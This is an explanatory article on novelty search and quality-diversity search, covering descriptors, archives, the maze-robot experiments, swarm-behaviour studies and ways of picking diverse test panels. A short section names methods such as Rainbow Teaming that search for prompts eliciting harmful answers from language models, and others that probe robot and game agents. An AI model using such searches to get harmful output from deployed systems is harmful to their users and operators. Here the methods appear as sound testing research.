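# Novelty search and quality-diversity search: building behaviourally diverse sets of agents and using them to test learned systems

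## What does it mean to collect agents that behave differently?

Novelty search and quality-diversity (QD) search build collections of agents or test cases that differ in what they do. Both belong to evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. Novelty search rewards an agent for behaving differently from earlier agents. QD search also requires each member of the collection to perform well compared with others that behave similarly.

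Collections of agents that behave differently are useful for testing learned systems. Suppose an engineer wants to know how a trained game-playing agent copes with unfamiliar partners, and has a thousand candidate partners but computing time to test only fifty. The fifty highest scorers may all follow one successful strategy. If nine hundred of the thousand do nearly the same thing, so will about forty-five of fifty chosen at random, and a strategy that only two candidates follow will be missing from roughly nine in ten such draws. The engineer can't try every selection either, since there are about 10^85 of them. The engineer therefore needs a measure of how different two agents are and a rule for using it to choose the fifty.

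### Policy, descriptor and archive

In this field, an agent is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) define an agent more formally as a function from everything that has happened so far to the next action.

The standard illustration is a simulated robot in a maze, which *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) used to compare ways of searching for good policies. The robot has six rangefinders, each measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, and four sensors that indicate roughly where the goal is. A neural network converts these readings into two forces, one that turns the robot and one that propels it. Each run stops after a fixed time.

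A run produces a long record of positions and movements, from which the experimenter derives a quality score and a behaviour descriptor. The quality score, or fitness, measures how well the policy did its task. In the maze it is f = b − d, where d is the robot's final distance from the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers or labels that summarises what the policy did, regardless of how well it did the task. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final coordinates, (x, y).

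The behaviour space is the set of all possible descriptor values, with a distance defined between them. For the maze robot, it is the floor of the maze. Two robots stuck in the same corner are close together in this space, while a robot that never leaves the start is far from one that reaches the goal. The quality score cannot replace this distance, because robots that end up equally far from the goal get equal scores even if they are on opposite sides of the maze.

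A descriptor leaves out much of an agent's behaviour, so whoever picks it decides which differences count. If it records only a robot's final position, two robots that reach the same corner count as the same, even if they take different routes or move at different speeds. For a walking robot, the experimenter might care about gait rather than destination, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the pattern of foot contacts as an example of a suitable descriptor.

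The archive is the collection of policies that a search compares new policies against and usually returns at the end. Each entry contains a policy, its descriptor and, in QD search, its quality score. Novelty search stores policies that were unusual when they first appeared, whereas MAP-Elites, a widely used QD algorithm, stores the best policy found in each region of behaviour space.

### Different weights, same behaviour

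It may seem simpler to skip the descriptor and compare the networks directly, weight by weight. That fails, and a very small network is enough to show why. Take one input x and two hidden neurons, with output

f(x) = 3σ(2x) + 5σ(−x),

where σ is the activation function that each neuron applies to its input. Now swap the two neurons, moving each one's weights along with it. The output becomes 5σ(−x) + 3σ(2x), which is the same sum in a different order. The list of weights, however, has changed from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3), a Euclidean distance of about 5.1. By its weights the second network looks quite different from the first, yet no input will ever tell them apart.

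Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such transformations in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Reordering alone gives n! versions of a layer with n hidden neurons, a count that *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses to measure the redundancy in a network's parameters. Ten neurons with distinct weights give 3,628,800 weight lists for the same function. If the activation function is ReLU, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, there are infinitely many more, because multiplying the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive number such as 100 and dividing the weights coming out by the same number doesn't change the output.

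A thousand networks with different weights could all implement the same policy. It is harder to avoid networks that compute different functions but act alike in every situation they reach. Raisbeck and colleagues count two policies as the same agent if the probability of ever reaching a situation in which they would act differently is zero. For example, two policies for a robot are the same agent if they differ only in what it would do in a room it never enters. The descriptor groups policies much more coarsely, because every policy that finishes at a given point in the maze has the same descriptor, whatever its weights. *Quality Diversity* (2016) uses the term "genetic aliasing" for the case where different genomes (here, different sets of weights) behave similarly, and treats it as the main limitation of methods that seek diversity in the genomes themselves.

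Agents with nearly identical weights can also behave very differently. A slight change to one weight may make a robot turn left instead of right at the first junction, and the rest of the run then has little in common with the original.

The remedy is to measure what policies do. One way is to compare them on a hand-picked descriptor, such as final position. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general method, representing each policy by the actions it takes in a fixed sample of states. If the number of states is finite, the sample includes all of them and the policies involve no randomness, then two policies are the same exactly when their lists of actions match, even if their weights differ. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) likewise compares agents in a team by their policies' outputs instead of their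 parameters.

Even with a sound distance between behaviours, a set of agents can have a high average distance and still contain few distinct behaviours. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that a population can split into a few tight clusters. For example, fifty test partners might form two groups of twenty-five near-duplicates. Moving the groups twice as far apart roughly doubles the average distance between partners, but the tester still has only two behaviours to work with. Anyone choosing a small panel therefore needs a way to score the whole set rather than its pairs.

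### Choosing from a pool, or breeding new agents

Given descriptors, the engineer with a thousand partners can select fifty that are spread out. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also selects from a fixed pool, to test zero-shot coordination, the problem of cooperating with partners one has never trained with. For each layout of two cooperative games, it selects 12 test partners, from 24 candidates in one game and 60 in the other, using a rule that favours partners who call for different responses. However good the rule, selection cannot add a behaviour that none of the candidates has.

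An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of policies, often random, and evaluates each by running it. It then selects some as parents and makes offspring by copying them with small random changes to their weights, sometimes combining two parents. It evaluates the offspring in the same way, and the cycle repeats for as many generations as the experimenter can run. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm selects parents by fitness. Novelty search instead selects them by a novelty score, which is the average distance from a policy's descriptor to those of its nearest neighbours. The rest of the algorithm can stay almost the same.

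Selection matters more in a search than in a fixed pool because it also determines which agents will exist later. As a control in the harder of their two mazes, Lehman and Stanley kept the evolutionary algorithm but gave every robot a random score, so parents were chosen by chance. Four of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the goal, compared with 39 of 40 when robots were selected for novelty.

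A search does not necessarily beat a pool of random agents. Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) compared the two directly in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*. They simulated swarms of 24 very simple robots, each with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. Nine numbers defined each swarm: eight wheel speeds and the ratio between the two types of robot. This allowed about 190 billion different swarms. One collection held 5,000 swarms drawn at random, and the other held 5,000 that novelty search produced over 50 generations. A clustering algorithm chose 20 representatives from each collection, which the researchers labelled by hand to count the distinct behaviours.

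The outcome depended on the descriptor. With measurements designed for swarms, such as average speed and scatter, taken for each robot type and for the whole swarm, novelty search produced 8.3 distinct behaviours under one clustering method, compared with 6.3 for the better of two random collections. With features from an off-the-shelf image-recognition network, the random collections contained more distinct behaviours under every clustering method, in one case 8.7 to 4.7. Mattson and colleagues suspect that novelty search concentrated on swarms whose image features were new but which looked formless to a person. The labels are consistent with this explanation, since with those features 61 to 72 per cent of the representatives from novelty search were formless swarms, against 27 per cent from the random collections. A poor descriptor harms a search more than a random pool because the descriptor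 guides what the search explores, while the pool's contents are fixed before they are measured.

The researchers also tried the search without clustering. A person looked at the three most novel swarms of each generation, 150 in all, and kept the interesting ones. This gave 16.7 distinct behaviours on average, 38.8 per cent more than a person found among the same number of random swarms. The experiment had only three trials and the researchers did the judging themselves, so the size of the search's advantage is uncertain.

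### Agents as testers, and searches for test inputs

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) used the maze robot to introduce novelty search, a method for problems in which rewarding progress leads a search astray. *Evolving A Diversity Of Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reintroduced selection for performance by having simulated creatures compete only with others that resembled them. *Quality Diversity* counts this method as the first QD algorithm. The name comes from a 2015 conference paper by Pugh and colleagues, and MAP-Elites appeared the same year. Much of the early work produced repertoires of walking gaits for robots, but in 2015 one group used MAP-Elites to generate images that fool image-recognition networks. Researchers have since used QD search to test game-playing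 agents, robot controllers and language models.

In this later work, the target system is the trained model or agent being tested. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make the target system fail. A diverse collection can help in two ways.

The members of the collection can be testers that play with the target as partners, play against it as opponents, or try to break it as attackers. The 12 partners in the coordination study are testers. Their behavioural diversity represents the variety of partners the target may meet in use. Any quality score usually measures how well the tester itself plays.

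The search can collect test inputs instead of agents, with almost the same mathematics. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, defines QD search using a set of solutions X, a fitness function f that scores each solution x, and a descriptor function d that maps x to a point in a feature space. For every point z, the search aims to find the x with d(x) = z that has the highest f(x). The solution x can be a policy, but it can also be a starting position in a football match, a room full of obstacles or a written prompt. For these test inputs, f measures how badly the target fails, with higher scores for worse failures.

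*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) cites several methods of this type. One, MADRID, uses MAP-Elites to find scenarios in which a trained agent makes mistakes in a simulated football game, while Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that draw harmful answers from a language model. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the approach to robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, using environments as the test inputs.

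*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a search that maximises a single harmfulness score can settle on one effective family of attacks and keep selecting it. A developer who receives five hundred variants of the same attack on a language model learns about only one weakness. Diversity-oriented methods therefore sort attacks by descriptors such as style or risk category, and look for strong attacks of each kind.

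The two uses can overlap. Some researchers train an attacking model to write the prompts. The attacker is then a policy and its outputs are test inputs, and a tester may want variety in either. In most of this work the target stays fixed during the search. According to *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, few methods evolve both sides together, because such a contest is difficult to keep going.

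## How does novelty search choose agents?

Novelty search uses a novelty score to pick parents. The same score can also rank agents in a fixed pool, where no new agents are bred, but this ranking can be misleading because the most isolated agents may include two that are nearly identical.

### The novelty score

To score a policy x, the algorithm finds the k policies whose descriptors lie closest to that of x and averages the distances to them:

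ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and dist is the distance in behaviour space. The neighbours can come from the current population or the archive. Lehman and Stanley call ρ the sparseness at x because it is larger when fewer policies' behaviours lie nearby.

Suppose six agents each drive a robot along a corridor. An agent's descriptor is the point where its robot stops, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Quality also runs from 0 to 1. With k = 2 and an empty archive, the novelty scores are as follows.

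| Agent | Descriptor | Quality | Two nearest neighbours (distance) | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | B (0.05), C (0.30) | 0.175 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.90 | A (0.05), C (0.25) | 0.15 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | D (0.05), B (0.25) | 0.15 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.25 | C (0.05), E (0.25) | 0.15 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 | D (0.25), F (0.25) | 0.25 |
| F | 0.95 | 0.10 | E (0.25), D (0.50) | 0.375 |

F has the highest novelty score and the lowest quality. B is by far the best at the task but ties for the lowest novelty score, partly because A stops in almost the same place.

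The parameter k sets how many other agents count as an agent's neighbours. With k = 1, a single near-copy is enough to give an agent a low novelty score. With k = 5, which here includes every other agent, the score measures distance from all the others and so favours agents at the two ends of the corridor. B then scores 0.39, the same as E, although B has a neighbour 0.05 away and E has none closer than 0.25.

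Lehman and Stanley used k = 15 neighbours, and most later researchers copied them without testing that value. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, tested six values of k from 1 to 199 on six simulated mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each setting. Whatever kind of archive they used, k = 15 gave either the best success rate or one that was not significantly different from the best. Averaging over the entire population, with no archive, did worse than every other setting. Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023) make a more basic criticism. They point out that the average over k neighbours is only a heuristic for how crowded a region is, and that it gives a weaker guarantee of stability.

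### Choosing from a fixed pool

Suppose the engineer can test only four of the six agents. The simplest rule is to pick the four with the highest novelty scores. F, E and A score highest, and the other three tie for fourth place. If the engineer picks B, the panel contains two agents that stop 0.05 apart and none that stops between 0.15 and 0.70. This can happen because each score is based on a comparison with the whole pool, so the ranking doesn't account for how similar the chosen agents are to one another.

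Farthest-first selection starts with one agent and repeatedly adds the agent whose distance to its nearest already chosen neighbour is largest. Starting from A, the first addition is F, 0.85 away. Of the remaining agents, B is 0.05 from its nearest chosen neighbour, C 0.30, D 0.35 and E 0.25, so D is added next. C is then only 0.05 from D, so E takes the last place at 0.25, and the panel is A, F, D and E. The result depends partly on the starting agent, since starting from B gives B, F, D and E.

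The ε-net, a concept from geometry used in *Desperately Searching for Something* (Bowman and Grindrod, 2022), makes the difference between these panels precise. A set is an ε-net if every point in the space lies within a distance ε of some member and any two members are more than ε apart. The first condition rules out gaps, and the second rules out near-duplicates. If the space is the pool of six, A, F, D and E form an ε-net for any ε between 0.05 and 0.25. The panel F, E, A and B is not an ε-net for any ε, because avoiding gaps would need an ε above 0.25 and keeping A and B apart would need one below 0.05.

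A third method, clustering, sorts the pool into groups of similar agents and picks a representative from each, as Mattson and colleagues did with their simulated swarms. Four groups here would be A with B, C with D, E alone, and F alone. The grouping doesn't determine which agent represents each group, so the engineer can pick B rather than A.

Adding a near-copy of F shows how differently the three methods behave. The new agent, G, stops at 0.96. With k = 2, F's novelty score falls from 0.375 to 0.13 and G's is 0.135, so both rank below all the other agents and the top four includes no agent from the far end of the corridor. With k = 3, the top four includes both. Farthest-first selection starting from A picks G, D and E, and leaves out F. Clustering puts F and G in one group and picks one of them.

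Farthest-first selection tends to pick extremes, so a broken agent that behaves bizarrely is likely to be among its first picks. Clustering methods that minimise the average distance within groups are less sensitive to such outliers, but they tend to place more groups in crowded regions. If nine hundred of a thousand partners follow roughly the same strategy, such a method may split those nine hundred into several groups before it gives two rare partners a group of their own.

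### From a score to a search

In a search, the scores decide which policies have offspring. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, set out a simple version of the loop:

1. Create a population of random policies and an empty archive.
2. Copy members of the population with small random changes to make offspring.
3. Run every policy, old and new, and record its descriptor.
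4. Compute each policy's novelty score against the population, the offspring and the archive together.
5. Add some of the offspring to the archive.
6. Keep the most novel policies, old or new, as the next population and discard the rest.
7. Return to step 2, until the planned number of generations is complete.

Their own maze runs used a population of 100 and produced 200 offspring per generation for 1,000 generations. The loop doesn't measure progress towards a goal, so an experimenter who wants to solve a task has to check separately whether any policy solves it.

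Step 5 has several versions. In the original, a policy enters the archive if its novelty score exceeds a threshold, ρ_min. With a threshold of 0.2, only E and F from the table would enter. A threshold that suits the start of a run would admit almost no policies later, when most of the space is full, so the algorithm adjusts it. According to Gomes and colleagues, the threshold rises by a fixed percentage when more than a set number of policies have entered over the last few generations, and falls when none have. Other researchers add the few most novel policies of each generation, or a few chosen at random.

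The archive lets the search take account of behaviours that the population no longer shows. Suppose E and F are in the archive, and some generations later every member of the population stops short of 0.30. A new policy now stops at 0.90. Compared with the population alone, it would score at least 0.60 and seem new. With the archive included, its two nearest neighbours are F, 0.05 away, and E, 0.20 away, so it scores their average, 0.125. The same policy can therefore get very different scores at different times, which never happens with a fixed fitness function.

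A threshold on mean distance can admit near-duplicates. A candidate that lies 0.01 from one archived policy and 0.50 from the next has a mean distance of 0.255 and would pass the threshold of 0.2. Bowman and Grindrod therefore mainly use a stricter test, admitting a candidate only if its nearest neighbour in the archive is more than ε away. In their experiments, as the archive grew, randomly chosen parents increasingly came from its crowded interior, and their offspring failed the test. Choosing parents only from recent additions made the archive grow faster, but taking this too far left holes in the middle.

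### The maze experiments

The best-known evidence for novelty search comes from the maze robot. Lehman and Stanley compared selecting parents by novelty, by fitness and at random, running each method 40 times in each of two mazes. The methods differed only in how they scored robots. All three used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The population was 250, and each run could evaluate up to 250,000 robots. A robot's novelty was the average squared distance between its final position and those of its 15 nearest neighbours. A robot that finished within five units of the goal counted as a solution.

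| | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average evaluations to solve | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard maze: runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The number of evaluations varied widely between runs on the medium maze, with a standard deviation of 20,447 for novelty search and 48,705 for fitness search, but the difference between the averages is still highly significant. Novelty search also found smaller networks there, averaging about 25 connections against 67 for fitness search. On the hard maze, novelty search's successful runs took 35,109 evaluations on average. Selecting parents by their distance from the goal worked no better on that maze than selecting them at random.

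### Why rewarding progress fails

The hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal but stop at a wall, while the real route first leads away from the goal. One robot might get stuck in a dead end 20 units from the goal, while another finds the start of the real route but finishes 120 units away. Selection by fitness picks the first robot to reproduce, and its offspring can improve only by moving closer to the wall. The second robot has no offspring, though its descendants might have reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, call a task deceptive when selecting for higher scores leads to dead ends like this.

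Novelty search reverses the preference. Once a few dozen robots have finished in the dead end, another robot that finishes there has close neighbours and gets a low score, while a robot on the real route has few neighbours and gets a high one. Lehman and Stanley's first paper on the method describes how this leads to more skilled robots. Early robots drive into walls, and at first hitting a different wall is enough to be novel. Once robots have hit all the easily reached walls, only a robot that avoids them can end somewhere new, and eventually one of those new places is the goal.

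This works only if the descriptor distinguishes between places that are equally far from the goal. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

The argument also depends on the maze's walls, which limit how many places a robot can reach. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for fitness-based search. A robot outside the maze can always finish somewhere new by driving off at a slightly different angle, without getting better at navigating corridors.

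Deception is easy to demonstrate in mazes with dead ends near the goal, but it also appeared when Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, with 50 runs per method. The fitness score rewarded distance travelled in 15 seconds. At first every robot falls over, and one that topples far forward scores higher than one that has begun to swing its legs rhythmically but falls on the spot. Novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for fitness-based search, and its best robot travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Four in five novelty search runs found a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40 per cent of the fitness-based runs settled on fewer than four steps.

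*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that most ambitious goals are deceptive, because the steps that lead to them don't resemble them. One example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by picking the ones they liked. They produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, usually from ancestors that looked like something else. When researchers set those images as targets, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. The chapter also reports that novelty search did better than fitness-based search on a wide variety of randomly generated mazes.

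This supports the claim that a sensible-looking score can be worse than no score, but not that scores should be ignored altogether. Gomes and colleagues had the highest success rates across their six mazes when they selected for both novelty and fitness.

### Does the search sample behaviours evenly?

An experimenter can easily draw random weights for a neural network but has no direct way to draw random behaviours. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that novelty search does this indirectly, because in the long run it behaves like uniform random search in behaviour space. The next policy then becomes as likely to fall in one region of that space as in any other of the same size.

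Novelty search spreads policies out through a feedback loop. Policies in a crowded region have low scores, so the search selects parents from sparser regions, and their offspring land there. As those regions fill up, their scores drop and selection moves on. If a region becomes sparser than the others, its scores rise until the search returns to it. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx modelled this feedback loop and found the model consistent with one classical novelty search experiment.

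Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues later studied this process in a maze and in a task where a simulated arm pushes a ball, with 20 runs of each. The population kept moving even after the search had reached the limits of the behaviour space. Surviving policies were young and behaved very differently from their parents. An alternative score that rewarded only going beyond the area already explored drove populations to the edges of the space, and their offspring then covered less of it. The researchers also tried restarting from random policies without updating the archive and population used for scoring. The new population's offspring covered little of the space, and did so unevenly. When scoring continued to update as usual, coverage soon recovered. The even spread therefore depends on continually updating which behaviours count as rare.

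Real runs of novelty search fall well short of sampling behaviours uniformly. Gomes and colleagues divided each of their mazes into 100 equal regions and computed an index that equals 1 if robots finish in every region equally often. Averaged over the six mazes, the index ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the settings. Novelty search may still sample uniformly in the long run, but experimenters can't assume that a run of ordinary length has done so.

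Even uniform random sampling would leave gaps. If a hundred policies land at random in a hundred equal regions, about 37 regions stay empty because others receive two or more. Bowman and Grindrod argue that a search with an archive ought to do better than uniform random sampling in some respects, because it can use earlier points to choose new ones. They discuss searching a space of parameters, but the point also applies to behaviours. An engineer who wants fifty well-spread partners would do better to run farthest-first selection on the policies that novelty search has found than to draw fifty at random.

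All of this assumes that the behaviour space has limits. Without them there is no uniform distribution to approach, and advocates have described novelty search as "divergent", meaning that it keeps moving into new regions. Wiegand (2020) disputes this in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, arguing that the search does have an objective, which is to build an archive that covers the space without crowding its members. He ran a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space, measuring distances between genomes instead of behaviours, with 50 runs for each of seven population settings. In every setting, the archive's coverage stopped improving within 500 generations, although the archive kept adding points. However, he used the largest distance between any two archive members to estimate how well separated they were, while his own definition uses the smallest. The experiment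 is therefore stronger evidence that coverage can stall than that the archive was approaching an ideal arrangement.

### What the archive does

Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* that a large archive helps mainly by sending the search back to places it has already been. The usual explanation is that the archive prevents such returns, because a population with no record of the past could leave a region, forget it and later return as if it were new. Lehman and Stanley gave this reason, and Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) repeated it before revising their view.

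Salehi and colleagues' demonstration uses a spiral-shaped behaviour space, where a single number fixes each policy's position on the curve. The distance measure and mutation can both push the search outwards. Straight-line distance cuts across the turns of the spiral, so policies near the centre seem close together even when the path between them along the curve is long, and their novelty scores come out too low. If the number represents an angle, the same small mutation moves a policy farther on an outer turn than on an inner one. The researchers ran novelty search without an archive 20 times with each combination of distance measure and mutation. The runs covered the whole spiral only when distance was measured along the curve and mutation favoured neither direction.

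Real problems rarely allow such corrections, because nobody knows the true shape of the behaviour space. An archive worked as a substitute. With both biases present and an archive of unlimited size, the population first moved outwards. As archived policies accumulated there, the outer turns became less novel and the population moved back towards the centre, then out again. These swings shrank over time until exploration was balanced. In the short term, the archive steers the search away from where it has just been, and in the long term it brings the search back to regions it passed through too quickly.

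The archive has to be large enough to push the population all the way back. On the spiral, archives of 50, 100 and 200 policies failed, and reliable coverage took more than 1,000. A smaller archive can be enough when the search only has to reach one place. In earlier work on the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 policies, overwriting the oldest, and still solved the maze in all 40 runs. The spiral is also an extreme case, since there is only one path between any two points on it. Still, coverage is the more relevant test for building a varied collection of agents, and it favours a large archive. Gomes and colleagues put no limit on archive size and, with an efficient method of finding neighbours, this added almost no computation.

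They also found that archives filled at random led to more even exploration than archives of the most novel policies, at every value of k. A likely reason is that archiving an unusual policy immediately lowers the scores of similar policies, before the search has had time to explore around it. The advantage may not be general, because Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of archive in how much of the space the search could reach. An archive was not always necessary, since with k = 5 Gomes and colleagues solved their mazes about as often without one as with the best archive settings.

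An archive can help the search and still be a poor set of testers. If policies are added at random, the archive will contain many near-duplicates, especially from the early generations, when most policies still behave alike. A novelty threshold gives a better spread, but it admits a policy for being unusual when it first appears. A later policy that does the same thing far more skilfully will usually have too low a novelty score to be added.

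## Why does novelty alone lose rare agents that perform well?

B performs the task far better than the other five corridor agents, yet novelty selection dropped it. Farthest-first selection starting from A passed over B because B stops only 0.05 from A, and ranking by novelty score tied B with two other agents for the last place on the panel. Four agents drawn at random would include B two times in three and average 0.39 in quality, compared with 0.31 for the farthest-first panel of A, F, D and E.

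The novelty score depends only on descriptors. Whether a panel chosen by novelty contains a good agent therefore depends on where the good agents lie in behaviour space and how many ordinary agents lie near them.

### Where the good agents lie

Novelty selection keeps a good agent whose behaviour is isolated. If F had been the agent with a quality of 0.90, every selection method in the previous section would have picked it from the original six agents. A robot that solves the hard maze is isolated in this way, because it finishes where few other robots do.

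Good agents may instead occupy a small region that is no emptier than its surroundings. Suppose this region is 1 per cent of behaviour space and the engineer spreads fifty partners evenly over the whole space. The panel then contains 0.5 good partners on average. If each partner's position is random and independent of the others, the probability that all fifty miss the region is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. The engineer would need about 300 such partners to cut this risk to 5 per cent. Placing the fifty partners at regular intervals helps a little. A small, compact region can then contain at most one of them, so the panel misses it half the time.

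A descriptor can also omit quality entirely. Suppose twenty robots stop at the same point, but only one gets there without hitting a wall. If the descriptor records only the stopping point, all twenty have the same descriptor, and a method that keeps one of them at random has a 1/20 chance of keeping the one that avoided the walls.

If five of a thousand candidates are good, a random panel of fifty contains 0.25 of them on average and none about 77 per cent of the time. If those five occupy 1 per cent of behaviour space, twice their share of the pool, the evenly spread panel chosen for novelty misses all of them 60 per cent of the time, which is better than random choice but still more often than not.

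Random selection instead has the advantage when good agents are common but crowded together. If twenty good candidates lie in the same 1 per cent of the space, a random panel of fifty from a thousand contains one of them on average and misses them all only about 35 per cent of the time. Novelty selection gains nothing for the careful robot, because a random panel also includes any given candidate with probability 1/20.

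Adding measurements to a descriptor can shrink the share of the behaviour space where agents perform well. If good performance requires a value in the middle fifth of every measurement's range, the good region fills 20 per cent of the space with one measurement, 4 per cent with two and 0.8 per cent with three. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) warn in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* that an excessively detailed descriptor can draw evolution towards regions irrelevant to the task.

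Even a two-number descriptor can have this problem. In the six-maze study, Gomes and colleagues estimated that a robot heading for the goal never needs to cross about 30 per cent of the hard maze, 85 per cent of a maze with narrow corridors and 99.5 per cent of one that opened onto empty space. A search that sampled the last maze evenly would use 199 of every 200 evaluations on areas away from any useful route.

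### Good agents that a search finds and then drops

A novelty search with an archive can reject a good agent because a worse one arrived first. Suppose the archive admits a policy only if its nearest neighbour is more than 0.1 away, and policies A and B are closer together than that. Whichever enters first keeps the other out, even if B's quality is three times A's. Policies from early generations tend to be clumsy, so the first policy to reach a region is likely to perform worse than later ones that behave similarly.

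Parent selection adds to the loss because B's low novelty score gives it little chance of having offspring, so the search rarely tries small improvements to its best agent. Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters*, link this weakness to the method's strength. Novelty search explores well because it treats regions with and without reward equally, but for the same reason it can't build on a reward it has found.

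Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, measured separately how well search methods find good solutions and how well they keep them. In their test, each solution is a single number between 0 and 150, which also serves as its descriptor. Fitness has four peaks, and the highest is farthest from the starting population. Over ten runs per method, novelty search discovered all four peaks soonest, but its population of 20 did not reliably keep a solution near each one, while three methods that also used fitness did.

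An experimenter can avoid this loss by saving every policy the search evaluates, but must still choose fifty policies from a pool of perhaps hundreds of thousands.

### Formless behaviour that counts as new

Mattson and colleagues used novelty search to find swarms, with a descriptor that had many dimensions. They compared 20 representatives of the 5,000 swarms from novelty search with 20 from a random pool of the same size.

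The researchers used three kinds of descriptor. The first consisted of five measurements designed for swarms: average speed, angular momentum, radial variance, scatter and group rotation. The second consisted of five numbers from a network that the researchers had trained on pictures of swarms, partly with human labels. Both also had a 15-number version, which added separate measurements for each robot type. The third consisted of 512 features from ResNet18, a network trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs.

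| Descriptor | Distinct behaviours, novelty search | Distinct behaviours, random pool | Formless swarms, novelty search | Formless swarms, random pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed measurements | 7.7–8.7 | 5.7–7.3 | 32–38% | 28–39% |
| Network trained on swarms | 6.7–8.0 | 6.3–8.0 | 48% | 34–35% |
| ResNet18 image features | 4.0–5.7 | 7.0–8.7 | 61–72% | 27% |

The behaviour counts are averages over three trials, and the ranges cover different clustering methods and versions of each descriptor. The worst result came from image features of single-coloured pictures, where 129 of the 180 representatives from novelty search (71.7 per cent) were formless swarms that the researchers found uninteresting, compared with 48 of 180 (26.7 per cent) from the random pool.

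A swarm that settles into a circle makes much the same picture each time, so its novelty score falls once the archive holds a few circles. Twenty-four robots wandering without a pattern can keep looking new indefinitely, because they leave different tracks in every run. The pictures of these tracks are far apart in the space of image features, although a person would describe them all in the same words.

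High dimensions also make distances less informative. Points scattered at random in a square of side 1 are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some are clearly more isolated than others. In a 512-dimensional cube, the average is 9.2 and the standard deviation 0.24, which means nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. Image features are not scattered at random, so the effect on them is probably milder.

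The image features were of some use for sorting a fixed collection. On random pools, they gave slightly more distinct behaviours than either of the other descriptors, averaged over the clustering methods.

Clustering then made the losses worse. A method that picks 20 centres to represent 5,000 swarms tends to place them where there are many swarms. If centres were allocated in proportion, a behaviour that appears in only ten of the 5,000 would get 0.04 of a centre, so it will usually get none unless it lies very far from everything else. If 14 of the 20 representatives are formless, only six remain for all the other behaviours. One rare behaviour, in which some robots gather in the middle while others follow the walls, appeared only once among the 2,160 representatives in the whole comparison, and that one came from a random pool.

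### What a person recovered

Without clustering, a person found an average of 16.66 distinct behaviours among the most novel swarms, nearly twice as many as the best automatic method produced. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) had already proposed combining novelty search with human judgement for robot-like tasks and other problems where novelty search alone "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

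Much of the gain over clustering may come from extra human effort, since the person looked at 150 swarms instead of 20. The fairer comparison is with 150 random swarms, among which a person found about 12 behaviours. The researchers also tried Swarm Chemistry, an older method in which a person picks the parents of each generation, and found about 13. Novelty search still produced more behaviours than either, so its most novel swarms included rare behaviours that the later clustering lost.

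The researchers ran three trials of each experiment and identified 23 behaviours in total, 18 of them new for robots this simple. They were the only judges, and other people might divide the behaviours up differently. The swarms also had no task to perform, and an interesting behaviour need not perform well, so the study is evidence only that a novelty-based procedure can lose rare behaviours.

### Measuring performance directly

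*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) measured performance in a simulated chase between a predator robot and a prey robot. Evolved neural networks controlled both robots, which had the same top speed and moved in a walled square arena. The descriptor had four numbers: how long the chase lasted, the average distance between the robots, the agent's average speed and its average distance from the wall.

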